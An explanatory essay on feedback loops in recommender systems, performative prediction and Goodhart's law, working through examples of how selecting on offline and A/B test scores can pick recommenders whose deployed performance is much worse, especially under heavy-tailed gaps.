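# Feedback loops in recommender systems and heavy-tailed gaps between tested and deployed performance

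## Why can a recommender pass its tests and then disappoint?

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the idea to Tapestry, a 1992 email filter from Xerox PARC, and to GroupLens, which in 1994 selected news items for each reader that like-minded readers had rated highly. Those systems used ratings that people gave deliberately, while today's mostly use engagement, which is recorded user activity, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies, that engineers use as a target for ranking.

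Engineers test a new version of a recommender before they release it, largely on records of what users did in the past. A version can score well on those records and still turn out badly. Some of the reasons are familiar from any kind of forecasting, but a less common one is that a recommender changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, conjectured that this effect could occasionally create an enormous gap between test score and real outcome, so that the version with the best score might be harmful.

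### How a click becomes the next model

YouTube's recommender is a convenient example because Google's engineers have published a good deal about it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist and a second ranks the videos on it.

When a user opens the homepage, clicks on the third video, watches nine minutes of it and saves it, the system logs what the page showed and what the user did. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube accumulates billions of training examples a day and that each model trains on several weeks' worth. The main model takes a user and a video and predicts each possible response separately, such as a 0.2 chance of a click, a 0.1 chance of a save and an expected watch time in minutes.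 A decision policy, which usually contains a smaller model, then uses those predictions to choose what to show.

The engineers hold back 1% of the data for an offline test, in which they score the model on logged behaviour before deployment. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Offline tests are cheap and put no user at risk, so companies use them to screen models. But as Castells and Jannach point out, all the feedback in such a test predates the recommendations being tested, and no user ever receives them.

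Versions that get through the filter go into an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. At YouTube, one group typically holds tens of millions of people. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which 5% of traffic went to a new ranking model. The test compared time spent in the app, time spent watching, likes and comments. Watch time on the main app rose by 0.729%. That is a sizeable gain for a recommender. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues launched a homepage change that raised their preferred watch-time metric by 0.05%. At YouTube, launching a change means extending it to all users, who number in the billions.

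Engineers' time used to limit how many versions of a recommender reached a live test. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents at YouTube that write changes to the ranking model, score them offline and promote the most promising to A/B tests. The paper reports that the human workflow ran roughly one to ten experiments a week, while the agents run about a hundred. The company therefore chooses the best scorer from a much larger set of candidate algorithms (possible systems or settings), which makes the selection stronger in the statistical sense.

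After the launch, the new version decides what users see, users can click only on what they see, and their clicks become the log for the next round of training. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) similarly defines the feedback loop as a process in which people's choices supply the training data and the system's output influences their next choices. Some platforms retrain continuously. *CREAD* (2024) describes one with more than 50 million daily users whose models train on a live stream of data. YouTube's window of several weeks turns over more slowly, but once that many weeks have passed since a launch, every record in the window dates from after the launch.

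The test data come from the same log as the training data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that only recommended items get feedback, which skews both the model, through the training set, and the evaluation, through the test set. A later version of the recommender may therefore score well partly because its recommendations agree with those of an earlier version.

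*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild feedback loop at YouTube. Users tend to rate familiar videos more highly, so the model predicts higher ratings for them and the recommendations become repetitive. To correct this, the engineers now divide each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos of similar familiarity.

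### Three parts of the gap

Call the test score the measure, M, and the real outcome that one wants the goal, G. The gap is M − G, so a positive gap means that the test was too optimistic. To see what goes into it, put everything in minutes per user per day, with invented numbers. An offline test predicts that people will watch for 40 minutes under a new version. A perfect test on that day's users would have given 37. Six months after the launch, when habits and the supply of videos have adjusted, people in fact watch for 33. And of those 33 minutes they would, on reflection, call 24 well spent. The gap is 16 minutes:

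40 − 24 = (40 − 37) + (37 − 33) + (33 − 24) = 3 + 4 + 9

The 3 minutes are the error in scoring today's users (the estimation part). The 4 minutes are how much the score changes once deployment changes the users (the feedback part). The 9 minutes are the difference between the score and what users value (the value part).

Estimation errors come largely from missing data in the log. Most users have never seen most videos, and *KuaiRand* (2022), which introduced a Kuaishou dataset with randomly shown videos, notes that ordinary test metrics can't evaluate these missing user-video pairs. The pairs that do appear are not a fair sample either, and *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) built a correction for selection bias into a large video ranker. These errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. *NEXT* (2026), which describes a system that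 finds follow-up videos by reasoning about their content, notes that offline metrics reward repeating past engagement and penalise novel suggestions, even sensible ones. Offline tests may well underestimate an adventurous system for this reason, and this one raised watch time by 0.53% in live tests.

The value part is harder to measure because nobody logs G. *MTRec* (2025) starts from the observation that a click does not mean the user was satisfied afterwards, yet its evidence of better recommendations is a rise of about 7% in viewing time, which is also a measure of engagement. Some platforms ask users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test that counted questionnaire answers alongside watch time, but seven days of testing is weak evidence for its claim of "sustained user value". YouTube's engineers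 can also use survey responses, among about a hundred signals. Wang and colleagues concede that a model may score better offline on a badly defined reward while satisfying users less. They report their live results as percentage changes in an unnamed "YouTube-level metric", so an outsider cannot judge how much that metric differs from G.

The feedback part of the gap can be negative even when the feedback loop does harm. Suppose the new version is habit-forming, and after six months people watch for 45 minutes instead of 33, with still only 24 well spent. The gap is still 16, but the feedback part is now 37 − 45 = −8 and the value part has grown to 21. Someone who followed only watch time would see more engagement than the test predicted and conclude that the test had been too cautious. Checking only for falling engagement would miss this harm, because it shows up in the value part.

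An A/B test should remove most of the estimation part of the gap, because it records what people do with the new recommendations. But a week-long test on a small share of users gives the feedback part little time to develop, and the test doesn't reduce the value part at all if it measures success by engagement.

### Heavy tails

So far the gap has been a single number for a single version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how the gap is distributed across many candidate versions, especially at the extremes.

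A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. The main example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −a. The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, doubling x divides the chance by eight; with an index of 2, only by four. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang write their power laws with a density that falls as x to the power −β, so that the tail index is β − 1.)

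Extreme values are far more likely under a power law than under a normal distribution, the bell curve. For example, if a power law has index 3 and smallest possible value 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.87. Ten standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 10.16, and the chance of exceeding that is 1/10.16³, or roughly one in a thousand.

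| Distance above the mean | Normal | Power law, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 69 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 198 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 1,049 |

If the gaps of a thousand candidate algorithms were independent draws from this power law, the odds would be about three in five that at least one lay more than ten standard deviations out. Under the normal distribution one can ignore the possibility. A sample of a few dozen candidates, on the other hand, would usually contain nothing beyond five standard deviations under either distribution, so a company could work for a long time without noticing which of the two it was dealing with. (An index of 2 or less is worse still: the variance is infinite, and one could not draw up the table at all.)

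The gap is the sum of three parts. When one part has a clearly heavier tail than the others, it determines the extremes of the sum. For the total to exceed some very large x, either the heavy-tailed part must come close to x by itself or a lighter-tailed part must supply a substantial share of x. As x grows, the second possibility becomes negligible relative to the first, even if the parts are not independent. The feedback part could therefore be the smallest of the three for a typical version and still account for nearly all of the very large gaps.

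A heavy tail in the total does not show which part it came from, since a heavy-tailed value part would produce the same extremes without a feedback loop. The rule fails when two parts have equally heavy tails of opposite sign that cancel. This might happen with habit-forming versions, where a runaway rise in watch time is subtracted in the feedback part and added in the value part.

### The conjecture and what it needs

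El-Mhamdi and Hoang conjecture that feedback loops between a recommender and its environment might make the gap between tested and deployed performance heavy-tailed. If so, they suggest, optimising hard for the test score might select algorithms that are dangerously worse than other available ones.

Both uses of "might" are in the original paper. In its notation, ω is a candidate algorithm and L is a loss, which penalizes bad performance. The test score M(ω) is the average of −L over a fixed set of test data, and the goal G(ω) is the average of −L over the data that result from deploying ω. Because M and G differ only in their data, the conjecture is mainly about the estimation and feedback parts, with the value part as an aggravating factor.

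They also point out that if test scores stay within ordinary bounds, only an extremely bad G can produce an extremely large positive gap. The conjecture then amounts to a suspicion that a few versions with respectable test scores would turn out terribly, and that there would be more of them than a bell curve implies.

For the suspicion to be right, four things have to hold:

1. Deployment changes users, or the content they choose from.
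2. That change makes the gap heavy-tailed across candidate algorithms.
3. Selection on the test score then picks out the bad ones.
4. People come to harm as a result.

The claim that deployment changes users is the least demanding, and even a loop as mild as YouTube's familiarity bias would satisfy it. The claim that the gaps are heavy-tailed is much harder to justify. Many things online follow power laws, and the two papers that El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite at this point are about friendship networks and blogs. But a heavy tail over users or videos doesn't imply one over candidate algorithms. Views per video could follow a power law while every candidate missed its test score by about the same modest amount. The tail also depends on which candidates the engineers consider, since a hundred small edits to a working model are less prone to extreme gaps than a hundred models with settings drawn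 at random.

The paper proves that selecting for a higher score can lead to a worse outcome when the gap is heavy-tailed, but it mostly assumes that the gap is independent of the goal, and it acknowledges that the two are probably not independent in a deployed recommender. Companies also run a live test between the offline score and the launch, so a bad candidate has to do well in both. A recommender can also miss its target without doing harm. A version that falls far short of its score might only bore people, who would close the app. The paper describes a worse case, in which recommenders create addictive behaviour in potentially billions of users, and engagement figures would then go up.

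## How does a deployed recommender change its users and its data?

A new recommender can change the logged data in two ways. It can change which of people's responses the platform observes, without changing the people themselves. It can also change the people, so that they would respond differently even if the platform restored the old version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, illustrates both kinds of feedback loop with bank lending. A bank sees repayments only on the loans it approved, and charging a borrower a higher rate because he looks risky makes him more likely to default.

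Changes in users and changes in the data are hard to tell apart in a click log. Some models therefore treat them together and describe only how the data change, while others specify rules for how a person's taste changes.

### The map from a model to its data

Performative prediction is the theory of models whose deployment changes the data that engineers then judge them on. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace it to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Its central object is the distribution map, D, which takes a model with settings θ to the data D(θ) that follow once the model is live. For a recommender, θ would be every number inside the ranking model, and D(θ) would be the clicks, watch times and likes after the launch. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, the performative risk is

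PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

An offline test computes a similar average, but its data come from the previous model. If those data are plentiful and give a fair picture of current users, performative risk minus tested risk is the feedback part of the gap. (In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's notation, the goal G is performative risk with the sign reversed.)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it generates produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

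For example, suppose a model predicts θ, the number of hours a typical user will watch tomorrow. The platform sends more notifications to people it expects to watch a lot, and as a result users watch 1 + 0.5θ hours on average. Before the first launch, they watch 1 hour on average. The prediction that minimizes squared error on a fixed set of data is the average, so the first model predicts 1. Once it is deployed, the average rises to 1.5. The engineers retrain, the second model predicts 1.5, and the average rises to 1.75. With further retraining, the predictions go from 1.75 to 1.875 and approach 2, the value at which the prediction equals the average it produces.

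In its test, the first model's predictions were right on average, so its squared error came only from the ordinary variation in individual viewing. Once deployed, the model predicts half an hour too little on average, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error. Each round of retraining cuts this extra error to a quarter of its previous size. An engineer who compared each test with the live result would see the model getting more accurate. Once the process settles, feedback adds nothing to the gap between tested and deployed error, but people watch twice as long as they did before the first launch.

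If the response is r instead of 0.5, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the settling point by r. Retraining never settles if r is 1 or more. With r = 1 there is no settling point, and the predictions run 1, 2, 3, 4. With r = 2 they run 1, 3, 7, 15. The response can also be negative, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has predicted a jam there. Fybish and Susnjak call such predictions self-negating, as opposed to self-fulfilling. With r = −0.5 the predictions run 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settle at two thirds.

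*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) states the general result that retraining converges to a unique stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below 1. If the loss has too little curvature or the data respond more strongly to the model, a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

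In the watch-time example, the settling point is also the best model, because the deployed squared error is the variance plus (1 − 0.5θ)², which is smallest at θ = 2. The settling point isn't always best, though. Suppose notifications also make viewing more erratic, so that the variance of the outcome is 1 + 0.5θ, the same as its average. Retraining still leads to θ = 2, where the risk equals the variance, 2. Predicting 1 instead gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 1.5, for a risk of 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. This is the lowest possible risk, even though the prediction is half an hour too low on average, because people's viewing is steadier. In this theory, the optimal model is the one with the lowest loss after everyone has reacted, and a model can achieve that by making people easier to predict.

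Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, engineers can retrain their deployed model and see whether it changes. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

### Cut-offs, mixtures and memory

Convergence also requires that a small change in the model produce only a small change in the data. A recommender that shows only the top of its ranking violates this condition whenever a tiny change in score pushes a video off the list. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction exceeds one half and 1 otherwise. If engineers keep retraining on the latest data, the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

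Farina and Perdomo show that a mixture of models can be stable where no single model is. Their result holds for any training method with low regret, meaning that its average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If engineers pick at random among the models such a method has produced, no single alternative would have done noticeably better on the resulting data. They prove this without assuming anything about how people respond. In the cut-off example, if engineers retrained on all the data so far, the predictions would run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach one half, although the outcome would keep flipping between 0 and 1.

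They conclude that common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops, but this depends on what counts as runaway. In the watch-time example with a response of exactly 1, retraining each time on all the data since the first launch gives predictions of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.83 and 3.08 hours. The predictions keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly, and each is an hour too low. In the long run, the best single prediction in hindsight does no better, because the outcomes have become so spread out. The mixture therefore comes arbitrarily close to meeting the definition of stability while viewing grows without limit.

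In the examples so far, people respond to each model as if it were the first. In stateful versions of the theory, their history also matters, so tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as d(t) = Tr(d(t−1), θ(t)), where d(t) is the distribution of the data in round t, θ(t) is the model and Tr is an unknown rule. Suppose that average viewing moves a fifth of the way towards 1 + 0.5θ each week. After the launch of the model that predicts 1, average viewing rises to 1.1, 1.18 and 1.24 in the first three weeks and eventually approaches 1.5. The extra squared error is 0.01 after one week and approaches 0.25, so a week-long live test would detect 4% of the eventual increase.

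Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to people who respond to the whole history of deployed models. Rodemann and colleagues study what engineers can learn from a trial on a sample of users when both the sample and everyone else react. In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the wider population, so the trial is misleadingly encouraging. They prove upper limits on the error, which depend on the size of the sample and the share of its members whose behaviour the predictions changed. In an illustration with German employment records, where predictions help decide who gets job training, the limit rises as more people are assigned to training. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. These worst-case limits hold only if people's responses vary smoothly with the model, and they do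 not show how large the gap usually is or how it varies across candidate algorithms.

### When taste runs away and when it settles

Performative prediction does not specify the map D. Defining it for a recommender requires describing how a person's taste responds to what the system shows.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) models a user's interest in each item as a number μ, which is high if she likes the item and changes each time she sees it. The paper calls her interest degenerate if μ moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes μ to (1 + k)μ + b, and whether her interest degenerates depends on k.

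| Value of k | Interest after many showings |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Grows exponentially away from −b/k, up or down |
| Exactly 0 | Moves by b each time |
| Between −2 and 0 | Settles at −b/k |
| Exactly −2 | Alternates between two values |
| Below −2 | Swings back and forth ever more widely |

With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to 117 after fifty. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, it goes to 1.1, then 1.19, and settles at 2. Taste runs away if a stronger interest makes the next showing raise it by more, and settles if the effect wears off. (The first watch-time example is the same equation with k = −0.5 and b = 1.)

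Jiang and colleagues prove two results for the case where a user's interest changes partly at random. The first makes only a weak assumption. If interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further, it will eventually pass any bound, though it may come back each time. Even a taste that tends to return to its usual level can meet this condition, provided random shocks can always push it a little further out, and it may still spend nearly all its time close to where it started. The second result makes the stronger assumption that each step is limited in size and that, at extreme values, the average step moves interest outwards by at least some fixed amount. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity instead of coming back.

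In the paper's simulations, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest. An interest of 5 already means a click 99.3% of the time, so even if interest grows without bound, the click rate can barely rise further. Some growth processes do produce power laws, but unbounded growth in interest alone doesn't make the gap between tested and deployed performance heavy-tailed.

The main simulation runs for 5,000 steps, with the system showing five of 100 items at a time. Clicking on an item changes the user's interest in it by δ, and not clicking changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The researchers state that interest in every item then goes to plus or minus infinity, but under their rule this seems true only for items with a positive δ. For the other half, whose δ is negative, a click lowers interest and an ignored recommendation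 raises it, which brings the user back towards indifference.

Of the five recommenders compared, the one that chose items at random changed the user's interests most slowly. The other four soon narrowed their recommendations to five items, and the one that ranked items by δ, which measures how readily interest in an item grows, caused the fastest drift. A constant supply of new items slowed the drift and, for some recommenders, stopped it, because they no longer had to show the same items indefinitely. It did not stop the drift under either of the two recommenders that had perfect information about the user.

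In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a response to one item to predict responses to similar ones. They study matrix factorisation, a common design that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score s. The predicted chance that the user will like the item is 1/(1 + e^−s).

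The paper's main assumption is that people like items with positive scores somewhat more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores somewhat less. The difference fades at extreme scores, where people have already made up their minds. For an item with a score of 0.5 and a user of middling sensitivity (0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1), the system predicts a 62% chance that she will like it, but under the paper's formula the true chance is 79%. Retraining raises the score until the prediction is also 79%. The higher score raises the true chance to 85%, and another round of retraining raises it to 86%.

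The paper proves that if the items are varied enough and the user isn't completely indifferent to begin with, the vector that describes her grows in magnitude at every step, so there is no stable resting point. The magnitude could still level off, and the evidence that it doesn't comes from simulations on artificial items and on film and song ratings. Much of the result is also built into the assumed formula for the difference between predicted and actual behaviour, which is zero only when the user is indifferent. If people liked highly scored items slightly less than predicted, perhaps because they had grown tired of them, the same algebra implies that small enough updates would bring the user back to indifference.

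Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment at Facebook on people for whom videos with borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of what they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these people, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. They conclude that echo chambers can make for a bad experience. The experiment suggests that the recommender had been showing these people so much of this material that it reduced their engagement. But nobody measured whether their taste had drifted, and the same result could occur if their taste had stayed constant and the recommender had misjudged it.

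### Retraining on simulated shoppers

The simulations of Jiang and Kalimeris follow one user at a time, so they cannot show effects across a whole market. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They trained the first recommender on six months of data, then simulated the next two years. Each day the same people bought the same number of items as in the real data, but the simulation chose which items. A shopper picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise from a mixture of popular items, items she had bought before and items new to her. The researchers retrained the recommender on the simulated purchases every month.

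They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if nearly all go to one item. As the adoption rate went from 0 to 1, the average person's coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so individual purchases became more evenly spread, mainly among medium and heavy buyers. But for most recommenders, purchases across the whole shop became more concentrated. LightGCN, the most extreme case, recommended only the 20 most popular items, and the overlap between different people's purchases rose by up to 110%. The exception was NeuMF, which had the best accuracy in offline tests. With NeuMF, total purchases were about as concentrated at full adoption as with no recommendations, and people's purchases overlapped less.

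*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by largely the same team, repeated the study in 2026 with eight recommenders and added music listening from Last.fm. Shop-wide concentration appeared again on Amazon, where the coefficient for one recommender rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. The change was small in music. Individual variety still rose with adoption, sharply in music but mildly and less consistently on Amazon.

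The later paper also followed each simulation over time. Individual variety fell from month to month at every adoption rate, and the paper calls the gains in the earlier kind of comparison "illusory". That goes too far, because variety fell even at zero adoption, where nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, which draws 40% of the candidates from a person's own past purchases. To isolate the recommender's effect, one has to compare different adoption rates at the same date, and there higher adoption still mostly goes with more individual variety. Concentration across the whole shop grew more slowly over time, and the paper suggests that it was levelling off.

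The measure is also flawed because it covers only the items a person has bought at least once. Someone who buys only coffee and tea, in equal amounts, gets a perfect 0, while someone who tries sixty kinds of product but buys coffee every week scores worse.

### Why a long horizon rewards changing people

In all these simulations, users' tastes change as a side effect. Changing those tastes can also become the best strategy for a system that maximises engagement over a long enough period.

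Suppose a user clicks on item A half the time, whatever she has been shown. She clicks on item B 40% of the time at first, but each showing of B raises that by 2 percentage points, up to 90%. A system that maximises the next click shows A. Over ten showings, A gets 5 expected clicks and B gets 4.9. They are level after eleven, and over a hundred B gets 83.5 clicks against 50 for A. A system that maximises clicks over a hundred showings will therefore show B, because repeated showings change the user and make her more likely to click on it.

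Retraining alone may never reveal this. While the system shows A, the log contains a few accidental showings of B with a click rate of about 40%, so the retrained model keeps showing A. Showing A is therefore a stable policy. Showing B is also stable once the user's taste has changed, and it is optimal over a long horizon. Reducing the long-run loss here means switching from the policy that leaves her taste alone to the one that changes it.

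The recommender in Jiang and colleagues' simulation that ranked items by δ comes close to this. They describe it as maximising both long-term engagement and the speed of drift. The claim about engagement is doubtful, since the recommender ignored how much the user initially liked an item and lowered some interests while raising others. A planner that accounted for current interest would produce more long-term engagement.

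This can happen even if the system contains no plan for it. If engineers choose among algorithms by total clicks in a live test, a version that shows B will lose if the test lasts ten showings and win if it lasts a hundred. Longer tests reveal more of the part of the gap caused by feedback, but they also favour versions that change people in profitable ways. B could be anything from opera to gambling, and the arithmetic is the same whether she is glad of the new taste or regrets it. A penalty on every change of preference would therefore discourage both kinds of change.

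The simulations cannot show whether real people resemble this user, because the researchers chose the rule by which taste changes. Kalimeris and colleagues used a formula in which liking reinforces itself. Barlacchi and colleagues left out price, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty, and they say their results need checking against long-run data on real buyers. They cite a check on part of the pattern, a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, which also found more individual variety and less variety overall. But the experiment measured purchases rather than interests, which nobody observes directly, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A rising click rate on B could mean that the user has come to like it, or that the system has learned when to show it to her. Separating these explanations would require randomly varying what people see for several months and then offering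 everyone the same choice.

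## When does optimising an imperfect measure make the real outcome worse?

If a test overrated every version of a recommender by ten minutes a day, the version with the highest score would still be the best. The gap between measure and goal affects selection only when it differs between candidates. The damage then depends on the shape of the gap's distribution and on whether bad candidates tend to have larger gaps than good ones.

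The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which further selection on the measure stops helping to achieve the goal, from a strong form, in which it starts to hinder it.

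### Keeping the top scorers

The model is M = G + gap, where M is the measured score and G is the goal value. Each algorithm in a large population of candidates has its own G and gap. Engineers see only M, and they keep the fraction α of candidates with the highest scores, which means accepting every candidate above some threshold m. (Picking the best of 100 candidates is close to keeping the top 1%.) The model then gives the average G of the accepted candidates and the correlation between M and G among them.

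In all but one of the theorems, the gap is independent of the goal, so how good a candidate is doesn't help predict how far the test overrates it. This independence is enough to keep the average goal of the selected candidates from falling below the population average. For example, to pass a threshold of 2, a candidate with a goal of 1 needs a gap of at least 1, while a candidate with a goal of 0 needs a gap of at least 2. The better candidate is therefore at least as likely to pass, whatever the distribution of the gap. Strict selection can still do worse than moderate selection, which is what the strong form means when the gap is independent.

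### Normal and exponential gaps

Suppose first that goal and gap both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, which makes the correlation between M and G 0.71. The top 1% of candidates by score then have an average goal 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.4 for the top thousandth and 3.5 for the top millionth. On average, half of a top score is luck (the winner's curse), but stricter selection always raises the average goal.

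The correlation among the selected candidates still falls, to 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.19 in the top millionth. Top scores lie close together, so the differences between them carry little information about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation goes to zero, though extremely slowly, and call this a very weak Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls it benign because the goal keeps rising. So a falling correlation among the best candidates doesn't show that selection has gone too far.

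With an exponential gap, stricter selection eventually stops helping. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so if a gap is at least x, its expected excess over x is the same for every x. Once the threshold is above the highest possible goal value, good and bad candidates that pass therefore exceed it by the same amount on average. Among those candidates, the correlation between the measure and the goal is exactly zero, and raising the threshold further removes good and bad candidates in equal proportion.

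For example, suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gap averages 0.1. Without selection, the average goal is 0.50. Keeping the top 10% of candidates raises it to 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 if the engineers keep only the top thousandth or the top millionth. In this weak form, the extra selection neither improves nor worsens the outcome, but the engineers have to test more candidates.

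### Power-law gaps

El-Mhamdi and Hoang next consider a power-law gap whose density falls as x to the power −β, so its tail index is β − 1. They require β to be above 3 because otherwise the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined. The goal is again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Under a power law, the average of all values above x is proportional to x. For a gap that is at least x, it is

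x(β − 1)/(β − 2) = x + x/(β − 2)

A candidate with goal g passes the threshold m only if its gap is at least m − g. Its expected score, given that it passes, is therefore

E[M given M ≥ m and G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

(This holds as long as m − g is larger than the smallest possible gap.) With β = 3.5 and m = 2, the expected score is 3.33 for a candidate with a goal of 0 and 2.67 for a candidate with a goal of 1. The worse candidate needed a larger gap to pass, and under a power law a candidate that needed a larger gap also tends to exceed the threshold by more. Among the candidates that pass, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones, and the correlation is negative. It can get as low as about −0.5, when β is near 4. (Under a bell curve the effect runs the other way: the larger the gap a candidate needed, the smaller the margin by which it passes.)

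The table shows the average goal of the selected candidates under each kind of gap. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the three gaps have the same standard deviation, and the correlation between M and G across the whole population is 0.99.

| Share of candidates kept | Normal gap | Exponential gap | Power-law gap, β = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 14% | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
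| 3.5% | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| 1% | 0.977 | 0.959 | 0.941 |
| 0.1% | 0.984 | 0.959 | 0.828 |
| 0.01% | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.674 |
| 0.0001% | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.530 |

The three columns barely differ until selection is stricter than the top 3.5%. After that, the power-law column falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection. At a threshold of 2, a candidate with a goal of 1 is 5.7 times as likely to pass as a candidate with a goal of 0. At a threshold of 100, the better candidate needs a gap of 99 and the other needs a gap of 100, so the better candidate is only 2.5% more likely to pass. Nearly every candidate that passes such a high threshold does so by luck, and the correlation also returns to zero after turning negative.

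Choosing an average candidate can still leave users worse off, depending on what the candidates are. An average candidate is about as good as the current version if the candidates are small edits to a working recommender, but it may be far worse if they are settings drawn at random.

### When the goal has a heavy tail too

No candidate in the table can have a goal value above 1, so an extreme score must come from a large gap. If a few candidates are extraordinarily good, an extreme score might come from a high goal value instead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore let the goal follow a power law as well, with a density that falls as x^(−γ) for goal value x.

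If the goal has the heavier tail, an extreme score almost always belongs to an extremely good candidate, and the correlation among the selected candidates rises to 1. If the gap has the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme gaps, and the paper's theorem gives a negative correlation. But the proof verifies the sign only when γ exceeds β by more than 1. When the difference is smaller, the paper's formula gives a positive correlation that shrinks towards zero, and the average goal keeps rising without limit. Most of the top scorers then owe their scores to large gaps, but the few good ones are good enough to raise the average.

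So extreme selection becomes useless only when the gap's tail is heavier than the goal's by a clear margin. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result with a similar condition. The average goal returns to its unselected level if, as x grows, the chance that the goal exceeds x falls faster than the chance that the gap exceeds x, by a factor that grows somewhat faster than x. They call this return "catastrophic", although the outcome is no worse than choosing at random.

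Even with a clear margin, the damage may appear only under very strong selection. In one numerical example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang set β at 3.5 and γ at 7, with a gap whose standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, and the strong form appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

### Where to stop

From the case with a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be. Let ρ be the correlation between M and G across all candidates. Selection should stop near the fraction

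α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

which is the standard deviation of the gap divided by that of the goal.

| Correlation ρ | Smallest fraction to keep |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.99995 | 1% |

A team that launches the best of a hundred versions, as YouTube's automated agents could in a week, keeps about the top 1%. By this rule, its measure would need a correlation of 0.99995 with the goal, which no engagement metric is likely to approach.

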